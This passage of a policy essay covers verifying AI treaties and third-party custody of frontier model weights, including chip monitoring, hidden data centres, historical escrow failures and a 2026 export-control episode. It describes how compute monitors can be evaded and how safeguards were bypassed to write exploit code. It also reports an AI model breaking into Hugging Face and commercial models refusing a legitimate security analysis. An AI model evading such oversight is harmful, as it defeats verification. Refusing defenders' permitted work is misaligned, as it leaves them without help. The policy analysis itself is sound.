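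When the verifier could also repeat the declared work at known chip settings, among other restrictions, the ceiling fell to 5.9 percent. This is a large improvement, but in a 100,000-chip data centre it is still equivalent to 5,900 chips. At the useful speed assumed earlier, those could reach the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about seven weeks. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place, which the verifier would have to establish separately.

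The pattern of current a chip draws over time gives more information about its workload than the total does. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, answering requests or training a small model. A program trained on the current from declared work flagged anything that didn't match. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. Over a day of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

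Two other teams took the opposite approach in 2026 and built programs that learn to recognise training from labelled examples. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 percent accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari 98 percent. When training was disguised in one way that was absent from the examples, detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent for Gargiulo and Kulp and to 43 percent for Rahman and Tajdari. An extra test raised Gargiulo and Kulp's figure to at least 98 percent. Kimpson did not try that disguise, so it is unknown how well the newer method detects it.

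Kimpson's method also depends on recordings that contain only the declared work. Adding 18 periods of training to the 340 periods used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one hidden run completely, and it showed no sign of a fault. A verifier would therefore have to witness the recordings being made and regularly test the monitor by running known training.

The experiment covered one chip and a model with 168 million parameters. It produced one false alarm, which is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but if the same rate held, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be an innocent repair job. The monitor would need to become far more selective, or combine evidence from many chips, before inspectors could follow up on its alarms.

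### Chips that nobody declared

Meters and taps can only monitor data centres that are known to exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that, as dangerous models came to need fewer chips, an AI agreement's methods for finding hidden chips would become unworkable before its methods for monitoring known chips or tracking new ones.

Whether satellites can find a data centre depends mostly on its size. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment, so satellites can usually find it if nobody has tried to hide it. In one test, a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones in its sample. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can confidently rule out a deliberately hidden site with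 computing power equal to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

Even a site at the bottom of that range could reach the European Union's threshold in about a month. As training becomes more efficient, sites too small for satellites to find reliably will be able to produce an equally capable model.

Sales records are a useful second source. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is about 5 percent of the total, more than three times the share that Plan A assumes governments would miss. Intelligence agencies may know more than is public, and a missing chip is not necessarily part of a secret project.

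New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips than search for data centres. They also note that developers are getting better at dividing one training run among many sites, so a violation might not require any large building. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that training this way will become almost as efficient as training in one place. Inspectors would then have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones.

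### Checking without learning the model

To repeat part of a training run, a verifier needs the weights, the program and the data, which are the secrets a developer most wants to keep from rivals. Arms inspectors have faced a milder form of this problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They did so with little disruption by measuring neutrons from the warheads. The paper notes that no comparable physical measurement would show whether an AI system is dangerous.

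Harack and colleagues' answer is a data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard together, preferably in a neutral country. It would work as follows:

1. While the developer's chips work, they or separate devices on the network produce fingerprints of the programs, data and weights, which go to the verifier.
2. The verifier later chooses some of the fingerprints, and the developer sends the encrypted originals to the shared data centre.
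3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the fingerprints, and then run tests whose code both sides have reviewed.
4. Only the result leaves, and it may be a single bit meaning "complies" or "does not comply".

Nothing would enter or leave the building unless both sides agreed, and either side might have the right to wipe the computers on its own in an emergency. Harack and colleagues suggest several such centres in different countries, so that no host could demand favours by threatening to close the only one. The centres could eventually train and run models as well. A country that left the agreement would then lose the chips it had placed there, which would give members a reason to stay.

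Harack and colleagues say construction could plausibly start at once, but they acknowledge that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. Custody adds a further difficulty, because sending weights to a separate centre for testing creates another copy to protect. A custodian that already holds the model could avoid this by letting both sides inspect its building and running the tests there.

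Automatic tests will sometimes give unclear results, and an expert might then need to look at the material. Unlike a computer's memory, the expert's memory cannot be wiped in a way that outsiders can confirm. Harack and colleagues suggest restrictions on the experts afterwards, ranging from a ban of some years on working for any government or major AI company to years of living in isolation. They consider the harshest version unworkable in most cases.

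The shared data centre also needs chips that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Taps and sensors can use older, simpler chips, which the parties could manufacture together or check by taking random samples apart. But repeating a training run requires powerful AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer could convert its program to run on the verifier's own hardware. The verifier could instead simulate the developer's chip in software, but one expert they interviewed estimated that this would take about 10,000 times the normal computation, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

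Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that does not need a chip that all parties trust. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and take fingerprints of all the traffic. The operator would keep the original data. An auditor could later pick fingerprints at random and require the operator to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

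Each side would supply some of the device's parts and monitor the parts supplied by the other. Passive glass splitters would divide the light in the optical cables, giving the operator its own copy of everything sent to the auditor, so it could confirm that only fingerprints had gone out. The device would also replace certain details of the traffic with random numbers, so that nobody could hide messages in them. Either side could hide messages in the numbers if it chose them alone, so each would commit to its own secret number, and the two sides would then reveal their numbers together and combine them.

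The device would make it harder to get the results of secret work out of a data centre, but an operator could still use a hidden model inside the building, for example to do research. The design also assumes that guards and inspectors have found every other way for data to leave. No one has yet built the hardware. A simulation in ordinary software handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries about 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues point to network equipment that already works at such speeds, and estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

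## Whether the custodian can be trusted

A custodian can fail in at least five ways: outsiders or staff may steal the models it holds, its own managers may misuse them, its host government may put pressure on it, it may come to depend on developers for money or expertise, and it may refuse access or go bankrupt when somebody urgently needs a model. Random checks can reveal that a custodian has lost a model, but not that it intends to misuse one. People have proposed safeguards against each failure, but these add delay, expense or more people to trust.

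### Theft and misuse from inside

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to reduce the risks if the US government took direct control of all AGI development. Such a project would hold the weights, the chips and the expertise together, so many of its internal safeguards would also suit a custodian.

Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block major decisions, such as training a new model. One team would estimate the risks and a separate team would manage them. Employees could raise safety concerns through a channel that had to resolve them, and a representative could speak for anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. The project would also prepare plans for theft of the weights and for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

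A custodian could give a similar board a veto over every release and ensure that nobody who approves a release can also carry it out. Splitting the decryption key among several employees would stop a lone thief. The main drawback is delay, since each use of the model would need several people. It may also be hard to find board members who understand frontier AI and have no ties to a developer.

Background checks would help against spies but would shrink the pool of staff. Ball, a former White House adviser, estimates in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies. Ball uses this figure to argue against nationalising those companies. A custodian that hired only citizens of its host country would also have fewer people to choose from, and other countries would have less reason to trust it.

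### Crypto AG: a neutral address with secret owners

For decades governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland that American and West German intelligence secretly controlled. Dover and Aldrich's *Cryptography and the Global South* traces the arrangement to a 1951 dinner in Washington, where the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed with the American codebreaker William Friedman to limit sales of the best machines. The company later weakened the encryption in some of its machines so that the United States and a few partners could read messages the buyers believed were secure.

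According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, each bought half of the Swiss company Crypto AG in June 1970, and the CIA became the sole owner in June 1994. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring explain that intermediaries hid the new owners' identity even from the company's employees. Dover and Aldrich write that more than 120 countries bought its cipher machines, trusting Switzerland's reputation for neutrality and advanced technology.

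Public suspicion did little to stop the operation. The journalist James Bamford described the arrangement in a book in 1982, and the company dismissed the account as rumour. In the 1990s one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, accused it of selling rigged equipment after Iran arrested and released him. The company denied that too. Journalists obtained fuller records only in 2018.

Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had reliable information from autumn 1993 about who owned Crypto AG and about its weak machines, according to *Affaire Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence. The service used what it learned to read messages itself, later with American agreement. It did not tell the defence ministers of the time, and the government as a whole learned of the affair only in 2019.

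The committee warns that foreign intelligence services have an interest in hiding behind Swiss companies because those companies benefit from Switzerland's neutral image. It also concludes that Swiss law allows the national intelligence service and a foreign one to jointly use a Swiss company to gather information about other countries. Swissinfo quotes the lawyer Oliver Diggelmann, who considers the affair a clear violation of neutrality, and the political scientist Laurent Goetschel, who thinks the question of neutrality matters only if the authorities knew.

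A custodian's address is therefore weak evidence of who owns or has infiltrated it. Technical skill protected customers better than location did. The committee found that the Crypto AG machines Switzerland itself used were secure, and that Swiss experts could find and repair weaknesses in various devices. But another Swiss manufacturer sold unreliable machines to the federal government, so buying from a domestic company was not enough.

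The Crypto AG case is weaker evidence against a custodian whose owners are publicly known and whose hardware and software every party can inspect. Crypto AG sold machines to customers who had few means of finding the flaws, and it never held property for rivals who were watching each other. Honest neutral companies would also have left no scandal for historians to study. Disclosing ownership and allowing inspection is the appropriate safeguard, but each party would need its own experts, and inspectors might learn enough to help an attacker.

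### The Clipper chip: two key holders, one government

On 16 April 1993 the US government announced a plan for encrypted telephones that its agencies could still tap. Manufacturers could choose to use Clipper, a government-designed chip that encrypted calls. The plan was meant to make calls more private while meeting the needs of law enforcement, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

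Each chip had its own 80-bit key, which the government would split into two components. One would go to NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and the other to a division of the Treasury. One component alone would not make decryption any easier, according to a description of the plan circulated by Godwin (1994), a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Agencies with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both components.

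The split protected people against a dishonest official in one agency, but both agencies belonged to the US executive branch. NIST told the Senate that the NSA had developed the concepts to meet law enforcement's needs. CPSR (1993), an association of computer professionals, objected that users outside the United States were unlikely to buy security products whose keys the US government held. The government adopted NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) anyway and withdrew it in October 2015.

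The chip also had a technical flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found in 1994. Users could forge the data that investigators needed to decrypt a call. The receiving chip checked this data with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could keep trying until a forgery passed. The two agencies would then have held genuine keys that could not decrypt the call. A custodian of model weights would be in a similar position if a developer found a way to run the model without the custodian's key.

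The Clipper plan suggests that splitting a key does not make its holders neutral unless they answer to different authorities. It is not evidence that NIST or the Treasury abused the keys, or that critics would have accepted independent holders. Many critics opposed wiretap access to private calls no matter who held the keys, though that objection applies less strongly to a company's model than to people's conversations. Choosing key holders from different countries or branches of government is the obvious safeguard, but they would take longer to agree and could more easily block one another.

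### What the host state did in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they shared an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. A custodian would therefore have had to hold both.

Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., gave no specific details of the security concern. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent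 it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. The model had found several software flaws and, in one case, written code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that less capable ones could do the same. The administration said Anthropic had been uncooperative. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

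On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

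Anthropic kept the weights throughout, so this was regulation rather than custody. But it shows how little a host government needs to do to stop a model from being used. A custodian in the United States could receive the same kind of letter, and an international one would be especially exposed because it would employ foreign nationals. Chris McGuire, a former US official, explains in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that export law can require a licence before a foreigner inside the country receives a controlled item. The custodian's foreign staff might then lose access to the model they were guarding.

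The episode is weaker evidence about whether a state could force a custodian to hand over a model, because the government only ordered Anthropic to withhold access. Anthropic is also a private company, whereas a treaty could give an international body legal immunities that Anthropic lacked. But those immunities would not physically protect the body's building from the host country.

Splitting the key that unlocks a model's weights offers some protection. If three countries each host the holder of one share, and any two shares unlock the weights, no single country can unlock them or keep them locked. Two of the countries could still act together, and the country where the chips are could cut their power or seize them while the weights were unlocked. Spreading the chips across countries as well would cost more and give thieves more sites to attack.

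Legal limits on the host state would help too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) finds that the Commerce Department regularly sends private letters restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. The Atlantic Council wants public criteria for restricting a model, a notice period and a right of appeal. The government would have to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm before issuing an emergency order, and send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

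The expiry date would have made no difference in June, because the restrictions lasted less than 30 days. A notice period and a written finding would have mattered more, though they could delay the response to a real emergency. The government has moved slowly towards such openness. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that officials finalised a framework for frontier models in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still found it unclear which models the framework covered.

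National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* quotes President Macron of France, who warned that American AI companies would also suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Countries that fear being cut off by a host state have a reason to prefer models they can download, because no custodian controls them.

### Money and expertise from developers

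A custodian needs chips and skilled staff, and developers have most of both. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to place technical staff alongside government evaluators and to give the government a significant amount of computing power for tests and research. This should improve the tests, but it also lets the company influence how well its examiner can work.

The main government tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. The Atlantic Council wants CAISI to lead safety reviews but says it is underfunded and has no confirmed director. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. The researchers may well be right, but a rival country would be more likely to believe a custodian that reached the same conclusion using its own staff and chips.

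Ball would rely partly on private organisations, such as METR, to verify developers' safety claims. Private verifiers could bring expertise that governments lack, but their independence would be doubtful if developers chose and paid them. One remedy is a compulsory fee on all large developers, set by law and collected by a public body, so that no company could punish an unwelcome decision by withdrawing its money. Developers would probably pass the fee on to customers, and the custodian would still have to compete with developers for staff.

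The custodian's dependence on companies for information is harder to remove. The Atlantic Council points out that companies may stop sharing test results if the results can be used against them, so it recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer. A custodian could follow this advice by running its own tests on the model it holds, but this would add expense.

### Refusal and collapse

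A custodian that never releases anything prevents misuse but may also stop people from defending themselves. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes how Hugging Face's security team asked commercial frontier models to help analyse the July 2026 break-in by the unreleased OpenAI model. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained malicious code, so the team used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

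OpenMined thinks a provider could make a narrow exception if it could verify that the logs came from Hugging Face's own machines and that an authorised team was analysing them. OpenMined is promoting its own technology for this purpose, and admits that the technology would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. A custodian could approve important defenders in advance, so it would not have to check their identity during an attack, but an attacker could steal an approved team's credentials.

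The people who make decisions also have to be reachable quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, a system that sends urgent intelligence to the US president and other top officials. In its first year, around 1960, it cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A custodian would need a similar channel and staff on duty at all hours.

A custodian might also collapse, and the aftermath of the Crypto AG affair shows how a host state can cause this by accident. In June 2020 the Swiss government postponed decisions on export applications from two successor companies until a criminal inquiry ended. The parliamentary committee found that the defence ministry could not say how the bankruptcy of one of them, Crypto International, would affect the army. The ministry began to investigate seriously only in September.

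A custodian could keep a financial reserve and name a successor in advance. A successor with a complete copy could take over immediately, but the copy would give thieves a second target. Giving the successor only a share of the key would be safer, but it would then need longer to start work.

### Project Glasswing and the concentration of power

Before June, Anthropic itself decided who could use its most capable hacking model. In April 2026 it announced an earlier version of Mythos, withheld it from general release, and gave it to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, an effort to repair flaws in important software. Ball names JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft among the participants.

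*Proposal*, a forum post, recommends making such early access standard. Major developers and the government would agree on a group of organisations to test each new model and publish regular reports on whether it was safe. At first the group would only give advice. Later, governments might require most of its members to approve a release.

A critic in the comments objects that vetted access would concentrate power. Developers already control frontier models, but they usually let almost anyone use them. With vetting, powerful organisations would choose or vouch for one another and gain a further advantage over everyone else. Governments and their contractors would pass easily, although some of them also break into computers. Skilled attackers would work harder to pass the checks than ordinary defenders would.

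The post's author replies that power is already concentrated and that two or three months of early access is a small advantage. The developer could also monitor how the chosen organisations used the model, and different groups could take turns. The critic answers that a few months is much of the time between models, and that the groups taking turns would probably be similar. The critic also expects the public to receive a permanently weaker version, as happened when Anthropic released Fable with safeguards that Mythos lacked.

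The critic's last point is the strongest. A short delay gives defenders time to repair their software, but custody of a dangerous model would usually create a permanent difference in access, leaving some organisations with abilities that others can never use. The process for choosing approved users would therefore matter more than it did in Glasswing.

Government involvement has not settled who should decide which organisations get access to a model. From late June, the US government approved which organisations could use Mythos. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Ball objects more broadly that a licensing agency would have too much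 power over such a general technology and would face pressure from all sides.

Supporters of custody can reply that two gatekeepers are less dangerous than one. Suppose that each gatekeeper approves 80 percent of the applicants who deserve access and mistakenly approves 10 percent of the dangerous ones. If applicants need both approvals and the gatekeepers judge independently, the proportions who get access are

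0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of deserving applicants

0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of dangerous applicants

The second gatekeeper would cut dangerous approvals to a tenth but would also reject a fifth of the deserving applicants the first had approved. It would help much less if both gatekeepers relied on the same list of trusted organisations.

Divided control reduces the concentration of power only if the custodian can veto uses of the model but cannot use it. A custodian that could run the model for its own purposes would be another powerful user. If it held only a key share, it could refuse requests but not start anything, so it would limit the developer and gain little for itself. The developer would also have to lose its power to act alone, or the custodian's veto would bind only the public.

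### Terms of a custody agreement

There seems to be no published custody contract for a frontier model. The table suggests terms that would address the failures described above.

| Question | Possible term | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order release? | The developer and at least two bodies that answer to different authorities | A deadlock keeps the model locked |
| Who may order deletion? | The same parties, after a waiting period | Thieves have longer to steal the model |
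| What if a state gives an order? | The custodian informs every party at once and asks for written reasons | The state may forbid disclosure |
| Who hears appeals? | An independent panel with a fixed deadline; the model stays locked meanwhile | A harmless model loses commercial value while it waits |
| Who gets emergency access? | Approved defenders, for a short time, with a review afterwards | Attackers may steal their credentials |
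| Who pays for a leak? | The custodian, up to a limit, with compulsory insurance | Victims or taxpayers bear losses above the limit |
| What if the custodian goes bankrupt? | The deposit never becomes its property, and a named successor takes over | Someone must pay the successor to stay ready |
| Can a developer leave? | Yes, after notice, but a dangerous model stays in custody | Fewer developers will join voluntarily |
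| What if someone buys the developer? | The buyer accepts the same terms | The developer may sell for less |

Deletion needs more caution than release in one respect, because nobody can restore the only copy of a model once it is deleted. But release may be just as irreversible, because the recipient can copy the weights. For ordinary requests, a custodian should therefore let requesters use the model inside its own facility, and treat the transfer of readable weights as a separate decision that needs more approvals.

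Liability is difficult because the possible damage has no obvious upper limit. A custodian could perhaps compensate a developer for a stolen model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, but not the victims of a catastrophe. International treaties on nuclear accidents address the same problem by making a plant's operator liable without proof of fault, usually up to a fixed amount, and requiring insurance. A custody treaty could do the same, but the participating states would have to decide who pays for damage above the limit. A very low limit would weaken the custodian's incentive to invest in security.

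The right to leave is probably the hardest term to negotiate. A developer that could withdraw its model at any time could leave as soon as the custodian refused a request, but one that could never leave might not join unless the law required it. As a compromise, the developer could end the arrangement for future models, while dangerous models already in custody would stay locked until the parties agreed they were safe to return.

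### What software escrow offers

Companies have used software escrow for decades to protect customers that depend on a supplier's program. The supplier deposits its source code, the human-readable form of the program, with an agent. If the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program, the agent gives the code to the customer, which can then maintain the program itself. The National Academies warn that "escrow" acquired many meanings during the Clipper debate, and this commercial meaning differs sharply from a plan to give police access to calls.

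Several features of software escrow would transfer well to custody. The contract lists the events that allow release, and the supplier usually has a period in which to object. The escrow agent can test the deposit by building a working program from it, and the supplier must update the deposit when the software changes. Under US bankruptcy law, a customer can usually keep its rights to licensed software, and enforce a related escrow agreement, even if the bankrupt supplier abandons the contract.

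Software escrow ensures that a customer gets the code when something goes wrong, while custody is supposed to keep a dangerous model locked. In software escrow, the supplier also keeps working copies and goes on selling the software, so the escrow agent doesn't hold the only copy. A bankruptcy clause copied from software escrow could release a dangerous model when its developer goes bankrupt. A custody agreement should instead keep the weights locked through the bankruptcy and bind anyone who buys them from the developer's creditors. A court could put the creditors' interests ahead of a private contract, so legislation would be safer.

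Software escrow is a good model for a custodian's procedures but a poor one for its security. Escrow agents normally protect programs with commercial value, and they would need much stronger defences to protect a model that hostile states wanted to steal.

### Deposits by rival developers

Competition law should not prevent rival developers from using the same custodian, just as it does not prevent them from using the same bank. The difficulties come from the agreements they make and the information they gain. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that limit production or technical development as examples of what it prohibits, and an agreement to slow AI down fits that description.

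A joint custodian could weaken competition in three ways. It would know each developer's release dates and unreleased capabilities, and a leak could help rivals coordinate. The developers might agree on a rule that delays all their models, which would protect the leader from a faster competitor. They might also set entry requirements that a small company could not afford, which could shut it out of the market if customers or regulators trusted only models in custody.

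Safety would be a relevant but uncertain defence. European law can exempt an agreement that promotes technical progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, if its restrictions are necessary and leave some competition. American courts generally ask how an agreement affects competition, so they might give little weight to a benefit such as avoiding a catastrophe.

Developers could reduce the risk by signing separate contracts with the custodian and letting it make decisions without consulting their rivals. The custodian could keep different staff for each developer and publish the same terms for all of them. These measures would duplicate work, and they would not protect an agreement to slow down together. The developers would probably need a law for that, either requiring the deposits or expressly permitting the agreement. Such a law would also give the host state more power over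 the custodian, so it should limit the orders the state can give.
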